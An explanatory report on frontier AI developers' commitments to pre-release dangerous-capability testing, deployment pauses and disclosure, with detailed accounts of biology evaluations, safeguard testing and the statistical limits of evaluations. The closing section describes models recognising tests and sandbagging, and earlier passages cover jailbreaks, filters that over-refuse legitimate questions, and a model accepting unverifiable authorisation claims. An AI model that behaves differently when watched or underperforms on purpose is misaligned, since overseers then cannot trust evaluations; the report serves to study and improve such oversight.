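# Pre-release testing, deployment pauses and public disclosure as safety commitments for frontier AI

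## What have AI developers promised to do before releasing a model?

A handful of companies build the world's most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, most of them have publicly promised to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, to hold a model back if they cannot make it safe enough, and to publish what they find. The companies made these promises voluntarily, often at the urging of governments, and the European Union and California have since written parts of them into law.

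A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A single general-purpose model can write, program, analyse images and, increasingly, act as an agent, using software tools to pursue a goal with little supervision. Which models count as frontier changes as models improve. In 2023 the White House named OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example, but today's leading models are far more capable.

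### From training to release

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a frontier AI model into stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, partly by rewarding outputs they want and penalising others, and alternate this work with tests until the model meets their specifications. Engineers then combine the model with filters, tools and an interface before people start to use it widely.

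The first people to use a new model are often the developer's own staff. This internal deployment can begin well before any outsider has access. Some models then get a limited release to selected customers or partners before a general release to anyone. Most frontier developers keep the model on their own servers, where they can change or withdraw it. Others publish the weights, the numerical values that the model acquired in training, for anyone to download. A developer cannot recall published weights, so the decision to release them is final.

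A company can keep a promise to test a model before release and still have hundreds of employees using the model before it is tested.

### The risks at issue

The promises concern a short list of severe harms, including the risk that a model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as misuse filters, monitoring, access limits and protection against theft.

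Cyberattack is the danger with the most real-world evidence. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal and state-associated groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, is more speculative. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to December 2025, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the necessary abilities but were improving at relevant ones, such as working autonomously.

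Company policies most often cover the threats of biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. In automated AI research, a model does AI research as well as a human expert and so speeds up the development of its successors.

### How testing, pausing and publishing fit together

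Pre-release testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities before outsiders can use it. The developer may do this alone or bring in a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests the company's models or examines its safety practices.

A deployment pause is a decision not to release a model, or to withdraw it, until stated conditions are met. A training pause is a decision to delay or stop training a new model. It is the stronger step because a model under a deployment pause still exists, so staff may go on using it, someone may try to steal it, and the company may use it to build the next one. A training pause prevents the more capable model from being created, but it costs the developer much more.

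AI companies usually publish a system card with each model, describing the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Some also publish periodic risk reports on the overall risk from their models, including models that only staff can use. The company's safety framework underlies both documents. It is a published policy on how the company tests for severe risks and responds to the results. Most frameworks set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards in place.

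In a hypothetical example of these commitments, a company plans to release a model in June. In April, its testers ask forty people without laboratory training to plan the production of a toxin. Half use the model and half use a search engine, and the model group's plans are far better. The company's framework sets a threshold of "significant help to novices", above which a model must have a filter that blocks such requests. No adequate filter exists yet, so the company delays the release to August and builds one. It then publishes a system card with the trial's design, its result and the filter's measured performance. A university biologist notices from the card that the company tested the filter only on requests in English, and writes to the company about it.

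The trial gave the company its only reason to wait. Without a threshold, its managers could have looked at the result in May, with the launch already booked, and decided that it was tolerable. The biologist could catch the gap in the filter only because the company had published how it tested the filter. Even in this favourable case, the company itself set the threshold, ran the trial and judged the filter, and readers of the system card see only what the company included.

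### From the White House to Seoul

The first major promises of this kind to a government covered testing and disclosure but did not oblige companies to delay a release after a bad test result. The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) sets out in full the eight commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to in July 2023. For all major public releases of new models within scope, the companies would arrange red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses and dangerous uses. The testers would include independent experts and would examine risks including weapons, cyberattack and a model's capacity to copy itself. For significant new releases, the companies would also publish a report on safety evaluations and limitations. Other commitments included protecting model weights from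 theft and marking AI-generated images and sound. Because the testing promise applied to public releases, it did not cover models used only inside a company.

The July text also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so it did not apply to a company whose new model merely matched GPT-4. The White House (2023) changed this wording when it announced eight more signatories in September. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the new version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced model. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen companies.

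The rule that connects a test result to a decision came from the companies' own policies. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed with a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with a Frontier Safety Framework. These policies center on if-then commitments: if a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability, the company will apply specified safeguards, and if it cannot, it will stop. The policies change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026.

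Governments took up the idea at an AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The group was more international than the White House's, with Zhipu from China, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

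### What the Seoul signatories agreed to

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, contains eight commitments. Each signatory promised to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Each also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

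The text sets no thresholds itself but requires each company to set out the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to monitor how close its models are to that point. The company may define the threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model. It should explain how it arrived at the threshold, give specific examples, and take input from trusted actors such as its home government "as appropriate". It should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed the threshold.

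Under the pause clause, a company will continue to develop and deploy a model only if it assesses that the remaining risk, after safeguards, would stay below its thresholds. "In the extreme", if no safeguards can achieve that, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The clause therefore covers pauses in training as well as deployment, which goes well beyond anything in the White House text, but the company itself makes the assessment that triggers a pause.

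Signatories promise to publish how they are carrying out these commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share what they withhold with trusted actors, including their home governments. They must also explain how outsiders are involved, if at all, in assessing the risks of their models and their adherence to the framework. Companies may change their approach as the science develops if they announce the change and explain why.

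Fortune (2024) pointed out that the agreement had no legal weight, defined no specific risk thresholds and did not bind competitors that did not sign. The criticism about thresholds is correct but a little premature, because companies were to set them later in their frameworks. The more lasting difficulty is that two companies can set very different thresholds for the same danger and both fully comply.

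### How many signed, and how many published

Four more companies joined after the summit, bringing the total to twenty signatories. Just before the Paris deadline, MLex (2025) noted that the number of Chinese signatories was growing. METR had counted twelve published frameworks by March 2025, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found the same number in September 2026.

A published framework does not necessarily contain a pause rule. The table sorts the twenty signatories by the halting conditions that METR found in their frameworks in December 2025. The list of companies without a framework comes from another METR page, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

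| Position in December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Conditions for halting both deployment and development | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Conditions for halting deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development only | Magic, Nvidia |
| Framework without either condition | Cohere |
| No framework in METR's count | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

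Six of twenty signatories had written down both halves of the Seoul pause clause. Of the eight companies in the last row, IBM had published a summary of its existing governance practices and Samsung a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six, including all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu), had published nothing similar.

Several companies have since rewritten the frameworks in the table. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from an advocacy group, credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. It also concludes that the frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Fuller frameworks are not always stricter. Of the changes Zhu traced between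 successive versions, 75% weakened or removed a commitment.

### Promise, law and pressure

All the commitments described so far began as voluntary promises. A company that breaks one may embarrass itself, but it pays no fine. Wang and colleagues add that the White House created no mechanism to monitor whether the 2023 signatories kept their promises. The companies' commitments stayed in place when the government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but no one in particular was responsible for enforcing them. Governments continue to secure such promises. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that six companies signed a White House commitment in September 2026. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) reports that several agreed to ten British-brokered principles that December.

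California law now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state can enforce this duty. Each company still describes its own thresholds, but ignoring them after publication can break the law. In the European Union, companies that sign an official code of practice must maintain a framework and send each update to the regulator.

Government pressure is harder for developers to predict. Fortune (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. Export controls are law, but they are not a published standard for when an AI model is safe to release. Fortune described the government's approach as one "with few rules or transparency". A developer can read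 a statute or its own framework before it starts training, but it had no comparable way to learn in advance which test result would lead officials to step in.

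## How is a model tested for dangerous abilities before release?

Developers test a model on tasks that resemble parts of a catastrophe, because nobody can directly measure whether it would help someone cause one. The work usually follows a set order. Staff describe a way the harm could happen and set a capability threshold for it. They choose tasks that stand in for the harm, get the best performance they can out of the model, and compare the results with the threshold. Then they test the safeguards and pass the evidence to the people who decide on the release.

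Testing for biological weapons abilities is a useful example of these steps because Anthropic did it on three models in quick succession. It released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Each Mythos model is also offered as Fable, the same model with stricter filters. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations doing biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

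### Describing the harm and setting a threshold

A threat model describes who might cause harm, what they already have, and what the AI would add. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 uses two threat models for chemical and biological weapons, each with its own threshold.

A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team working on new weapons could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

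The two thresholds need different evidence. For CB-1, the natural test is to compare beginners who have the model with beginners who do not. For CB-2, testers have to compare the model with some of the best scientists in the field, who are hard to find and expensive to hire.

OpenAI uses similar thresholds. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability if it can meaningfully help novices make known biological or chemical threats. It has "Critical" capability if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without human help.

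None of these definitions contains a number. They don't specify, for example, how much help counts as "significantly help," so Anthropic sets a separate benchmark score for most of its automated tests and considers results above it notable. The thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the recent changes to the company's policy.

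### The main kinds of test

Automated question sets are the quickest tests to run because a computer can mark the model's answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions that include images. Most of the expense comes earlier, when specialists write the questions and other specialists answer them to provide a human score. But a question set measures knowledge, and someone who knows how a laboratory procedure works can still fail to carry it out.

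Long agent tasks come closer to real work because the model gets data, software tools and hours to use them. Anthropic took two such tasks from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. In one, the model studies measurements of some RNA sequences, predicts the measurements for others and designs new sequences that should score higher. It gets two hours and a graphics processor for each of eight attempts. In the other, the model predicts which altered versions of a harmless virus will assemble properly. Each attempt can last up to 24 hours, and Anthropic made eight attempts under each of five conditions, so testing one model could take 960 hours of processor time.

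Human results to compare a model against are harder to get than computing time. Dyno had results on the RNA task from 57 skilled people, gathered since 2018. The virus task had no human results, so Anthropic compared the model with standard protein-prediction software.

Evaluators also use agent tasks to test for other hazards. METR (2026) used five tasks to examine whether Opus 5.5 could dramatically speed up AI research. One was a constrained version of a popular contest to train a small language model quickly. METR had ten working days of access and called its evaluation preliminary.

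In expert red-teaming, specialists in the hazard attack the model. Anthropic recruited people with backgrounds in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1. They rated the model's help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. They also rated each scenario's feasibility from 0 to 3. Experts can notice subtle errors that an automated marker would miss. But few people have the necessary knowledge, and a small panel yields only a few ratings, which may differ widely.

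Uplift trials, like the hypothetical one with forty people and a toxin, measure how much a model helps by randomly assigning people to work with or without it. These trials give the most direct evidence for CB-1 but are the slowest to run, since they require dozens of participants, supervisors and, for practical work, a laboratory. Anthropic ran two biology uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic scenarios. The company says it may skip such trials for a model that does not advance the frontier, because they would be unlikely to change the assessment.

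All of these tests measure what a model can do, while tests of its tendencies examine what it does when it has a choice. The largest tendency test that Anthropic runs is an automated behavioural audit, which places the model in thousands of simulated situations. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company had recently broadened its tendency tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents. Most of this testing is automated, but staff have to invent the situations and interpret the results.

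A model's tendencies also affect the risk that it will help someone make a biological weapon. In its audit of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. A malicious user might well seek such help by claiming to work at a vaccine laboratory.

### Getting the model's best performance

A model that refuses to answer a question gets no credit for it, even if it knows the answer. SecureBio, a non-profit biosecurity group, ran into this problem when it tested an unreleased model on four biology question sets. Once scores were corrected for refusals, the new model beat all but two of the other models on two of the sets. Those two, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions but did better on the ones they answered, so their raw scores would have understated their ability. The correction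 is imperfect, because the questions a model refuses may also be the harder ones.

Developers can largely avoid refusals that hide a model's abilities by testing a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safeguards. Anthropic used an early helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 for red-teaming and for its automated CB-1 tests. Participants in the human exercises generally also had web search, research tools and a setting that gives the model longer to reason. Even the helpful-only version refused or underperformed on a small share of the tasks.

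Time and hints also affect the score. In a variation on the RNA task, Anthropic gave each model eight graded reports from an older model's attempts and raised the time limit to 24 hours. Mythos 5.1 then did better on every measure. A determined user could learn from earlier attempts, so the score from a single two-hour attempt probably understates what they could achieve.

Anthropic also suspects that the helpful-only version was somewhat weaker at open-ended scientific work than the finished model. Weakness in this area was the main reason for concluding that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, so the red-teaming may have made the model look safer than it was. Anthropic observed similar weaknesses in the finished model and kept its conclusion, but with modestly less confidence.

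### Comparing the results with the thresholds

The table gives the main biological results for Mythos 5.1. The first three tests concern CB-1, the next two concern CB-2, and the red-teaming is relevant to both.

| Test | Benchmark or top of scale | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Average expert score, 0.221 | 0.58 |
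| Getting DNA designs past the screening of gene-synthesis companies | Success for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
| RNA prediction and design | 75th percentile of 57 people, then the best person | Passed the 75th percentile on both parts |
| Predicting which altered viruses will assemble | Score of standard protein software | Higher than the software |
| Red-teaming by biology experts | 4, comparable to a world-leading expert | Median of 2 |

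Most of the evidence suggests that the model crossed CB-1. It passed the benchmark on the virology tasks and scored more than twice the expert average on the question set. It did badly on DNA screening, but Anthropic plans to retire that test because it doubts that a good score means a design would work in reality. The company concluded that the model may have crossed CB-1 and, as with earlier models, treated it as if it had. Because the safeguards apply either way, the comparison now makes little difference for CB-1.

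The CB-2 threshold was harder to judge. Mythos 5.1 passed the initial benchmark on both automated tests, and one of its eight attempts at RNA prediction beat the best human participant. Anthropic still decided that the model had not reached the threshold. It describes these tests as early indicators of skills that are necessary but not sufficient for designing a weapon.

The decision therefore rested mainly on exercises with people. The biology experts gave the model a median rating of 2, meaning that it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two of the chemistry experts found its help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given a model the top rating.

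Anthropic also commissioned a planning exercise from Frontier Design Group. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher overall than the other three, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best non-specialist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

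That result counts against the view that the model cannot replace an expert, because on this task it seems to have closed most of the gap between a general biologist and a specialist. But CB-2 concerns world-leading experts, and a plant pathologist with a doctorate is not necessarily one. Every team also had the model, so the exercise could not measure how much the model added. The participants' opinion that they could not have managed without it is weaker evidence than a control group would have given.

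Anthropic gave four reasons for its decision. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas and tended to return to the same design regardless of the prompt. It accepted weak plans until someone challenged them. It occasionally misrepresented the findings of published papers, and it guessed at figures such as yields and doses without labeling them as guesses. A team without an expert to catch these mistakes might build on them.

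Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Opus 5.5. That model's *System Card* (2026) reports only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and no improvement on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

By November the results had risen again. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's review of the next system card, quotes its figures from two more planning exercises, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare earths, each with 16 participants and a 16-hour limit. Thirteen participants in the virus exercise and fourteen in the other said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the work, compared with 8.4 days to reproduce work done with Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and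 the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but was less happy with how Anthropic made it. He wanted to know what result would have changed it, and doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. The first complaint is well founded. A company may have good scientific reasons to decide based on expert opinion after passing its benchmarks on the automated tests, but outsiders then cannot work out beforehand which findings would cross the threshold.

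### Testing the safeguards

Testers measure a model's abilities with its safeguards removed as far as possible. They have to put the safeguards back and test again to find out what an ordinary user could get from the model. For biology, Anthropic relies on classifiers, which are automated filters that check conversations as they happen. It exempts approved researchers from these filters and pays outsiders who find ways past them.

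Filters can fail by letting a dangerous request through or by blocking a harmless one. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes BioTIER, a test that measures both failures. It consists of 542 prompts written by specialists with doctorates and divided into three groups. SecureBio believes a model should discuss the most dangerous topics with no one and a middle group only with verified researchers, so it should refuse an ordinary user's questions about either. The third group covers harmless biology and topics close to the boundary, which a model should discuss with anyone.

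On 29 October 2026, Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the prompts it should have refused, but answered only 37.3% of those it should have answered. If a company published only the refusal rate, the filter would look excellent even though it turned away most of the legitimate questions in the test.

Fixed prompts like these do not show how well the safeguards hold up against someone trying to defeat them. To test this, testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or disguising a request so that it gets past the safeguards. They also hold long conversations, since a user may approach a forbidden subject gradually over many messages. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessor, Opus 5, in conversations about biological weapons. A failed attempt to break a safeguard gives only limited reassurance, because the result depends on the testers' skill and how long they had.

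Overly strict filters hinder science. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. It continued to block virology and toxicology work that could be used for either medicine or weapons.

### Who receives the evidence, and what they decided

The results go to a small group of senior people. Under the 2025 versions of the companies' frameworks, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision together, while OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations to the company's leadership.

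Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in two forms. The public got Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, and vetted users could get Mythos 5.1, with looser ones. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 to the public with the safeguards used for Fable 5 and 5.1. In November, it again released a model in two forms, with Fable 5.2 available to everyone and Mythos 5.2 only to approved organisations.

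These safeguards are stricter than those CB-1 alone had required for weaker models such as Opus 5. Anthropic had not found that the newer models reached CB-2, but it extended the safeguards to more kinds of research that could be used for good or harm because tests showed the models were so capable in biology.

### How OpenAI tested a biology model

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum*, published on 30 October 2026, reports on the model's useful abilities in medicinal chemistry, genomics and other life sciences as well as its dangerous ones. The two often overlap, since a scientist who wants a better gene therapy and one who wants a more dangerous virus may both need to predict how a change to a protein will affect its function.

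OpenAI lists eight tests under biological and chemical risk. Four cover knowledge and practical problem-solving, including fixing a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. The other four cover how proteins and viruses behave or evolve. One of these, on predicting which altered viruses will assemble, has the same name as one of Anthropic's CB-2 tests.

Shared tests could eventually make the companies' results easier to compare, though each company still sets its own thresholds. OpenAI's safeguards broadly resemble Anthropic's. OpenAI limits the model's behaviour, uses system-level filters, and sets permissions according to who the user is, which it calls trust-based access.

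### What happened when novices went into the laboratory

Most of the tests so far take place on a computer or on paper. Making a biological weapon would also require practical work, where a beginner may contaminate a sample or misread an instrument. Hong and colleagues tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

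The trial ran from June to August 2025 with 153 novices, of whom 77 were assigned to work with help from AI models and 76 to rely on the internet. The researchers published their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group. Participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from genetic material. The main outcome was whether they completed a core set of these tasks, and the researchers also recorded success on each task and how far people got.

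Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core set, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.759). The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but no task showed a statistically significant difference. The most notable gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the other group succeeded, just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.059).

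Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI somewhat lowering the success rate or more than doubling it. Participants with AI also seemed to get further through the intermediate steps. The probability that this effect was positive ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

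The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists over a summer. It also shows why a high score on a question set is poor evidence of success in the lab. But it cannot rule out a moderate effect, even for the models it tested. Only nine people in the whole trial completed the core set, so the researchers could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

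The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. A model that makes fewer mistakes, or is better at diagnosing a failed experiment from a description, might help a beginner past the step where most people in 2025 got stuck. Small improvements at several steps could also add up, because a person has to get through all of them. We don't know whether this has happened. Better scores on computer-based tests can't settle the question, so someone would have to repeat the trial with current models.

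A trial of this size is hard to fit between releases. The laboratory work took a summer and the results appeared about six months after it ended, while Mythos 5.2 came out ten weeks after Mythos 5.1. A developer that wanted such a trial for every model would have to delay each release by months or accept results from an older model. Even a perfect trial with novices would reveal little about CB-2, which concerns well-funded teams doing research at the edge of the field.

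### When a test must be repeated

A model changes a great deal before release, so Anthropic tests several versions during training and bases its final judgement on both the version it intends to release and the trend leading up to it. Testing an early version can give warning of a problem but cannot show that the finished model is safe.

Anthropic's 2024 policy called for repeating the full assessment when a model's effective compute had increased fourfold, or when six months' worth of further training and better ways of using the model had accumulated. Effective compute measures the computing power behind a model, adjusted for better training methods. The second condition covered the possibility that a model can become more dangerous without a new round of pre-training. New tools, more time to reason or a better way of dividing work among agents may let the same weights do things they could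 not do in the original test.

By September 2026, the company relied more on judgement to decide whether a new model advanced the frontier. It had also stopped running some older tests of AI research ability because recent models had beaten the highest human scores. Repeating a test is little use when every new model gets nearly full marks, so the testers need a harder one.

Safeguards need their own testing schedule because a company can change a filter at any time without changing the model. When Anthropic loosened its biology filters in August, Fable 5's abilities stayed the same, but users could access more of them. After such a change, testers can keep the old results on the model's abilities but have to measure the safeguards again.

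SecureBio now runs BioTIER regularly for this reason. Between 29 October and 5 November, Opus 5.5 went from answering 37.3% of harmless and borderline questions to answering 56.7%, while its refusal rate on dangerous ones barely changed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 46% of the dangerous prompts to refusing 74%, apparently because of a new or stricter filter. xAI's Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of them in early October but only about 80% a month later.

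## What can a pre-release test miss?

A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because the test may not have brought it out. Release decisions still often rest on failures. A developer that wants to release a model with lighter safeguards has to argue that the model cannot do something, as Anthropic did when it concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2.

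### What a run of failures still allows

Suppose a model fails a task on all n tries. If the tries are independent and its true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, at least 95% of such tests would have produced at least one success. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n once n is reasonably large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

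| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still plausible | Successes at that rate in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | about 3,900 |
| 8 | 31% | about 3,100 |
| 100 | 3% | about 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 1 |

Anthropic gave each model eight attempts at its RNA task. Even a model that failed all 100 attempts at a test could have a success rate of about 3%, which would mean about 300 successes if its users made 10,000 attempts. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, and the test can't distinguish these cases. A persistent user needs only one success, and at a 3% rate someone who tries 23 times has an even chance of getting it. Lowering the upper limit on the success rate to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts, all of them failures. If each attempt took 24 hours, as attempts at Anthropic's virus task can, that would use 82 years of processor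 time.

The formula also assumes that the tries are independent, but repeated attempts at one task often are not. METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A hundred failures from ten tries at each of ten tasks may therefore provide little more information than ten failures, which are consistent with a success rate as high as 26% on similar tasks.

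Even a correctly calculated bound applies only to the kind of task tested and to a model with the same tools, instructions and time. Running more tries won't correct a poor choice of any of these.

### Weak elicitation

A model that lacks a tool it needs will keep failing however many times the test is repeated, so good testers spend much of their effort on the set-up. METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses the software that will run it and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the model six times on every task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all, and checks whether the model cheated or used up its allowance of text. The runs take about a day in theory, but problems arise and the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

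Outside testers have sometimes had less time than that. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Charnock and colleagues argue that short deadlines and limited access produce false negatives, in which testers miss a dangerous ability. With more time, testers can fix a faulty test, run it again or design a new one for the specific model. Access to the model's written reasoning helps them distinguish a refusal or a low-effort attempt from a real lack of ability.

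Tests can also overstate what a model can do. According to METR's *Notes*, a page of its less polished research, about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular programming benchmark's automatic checks would not have satisfied the software's maintainers. A developer that relied on the automatic score would have overestimated how useful the model was. For a safety decision, overestimating a model is usually less harmful than underestimating it, because it leads to unnecessary safeguards, but it can also use up testers' time on a danger that isn't there.

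### Tests that new models outgrow

When a model gets nearly everything right on a test, its score shows its minimum ability but not its maximum. METR ran into this problem when measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) acknowledged that its newly enlarged task set still had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not complete. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

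METR responded in November with a harder set of tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used these tasks to measure horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about one hour in March 2025. They estimated that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Capabilities are also getting harder to measure, for several reasons.

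One problem is the price of comparing models with human experts. In an example from the forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of expert work and probably cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. If models' time horizons keep doubling at METR's rate, the tasks will be too easy within months.

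Comparing models with people is also becoming less useful. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. When a model beats the people it is compared with, their results can show that it is better, but not by how much, or what it could do on a problem that none of them could solve.

Computers can't mark much of the work that models still do poorly. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the designs. None was useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these leave room for future models to improve, so they will stay informative for longer, but the scores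 depend on the opinions of a few graders. Developers could also take too much comfort from poor results, since someone planning a cyberattack doesn't need a model with good philosophical judgement.

The figure of 27 hours could be off by more than a factor of two. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. A plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a measured 27 hours anywhere between 12 and 62.

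Even the upper end of that range is below what one METR employee expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the employee guessed that by the end of 2026 agents would have a horizon of over 100 hours on the sort of software tasks METR uses, and doubted that colleagues could build tasks to measure it. The published numbers aren't enough to tell whether the guess was too high or the new tasks still miss part of what the models can do.

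### Models that recognise a test

Testers are less and less able to assume that a model acts in a test much as it would in use. Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests, which check how a model chooses to behave, and 36 tests of ability. According to METR's November 2026 summary of their findings, recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds of test apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap.

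A model that notices such a trap may behave better than it would elsewhere, so its good behavior in the test is poor evidence of how it will behave in actual use. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. The study shows that models can often tell the difference between tests, but it doesn't show that they exploit it.

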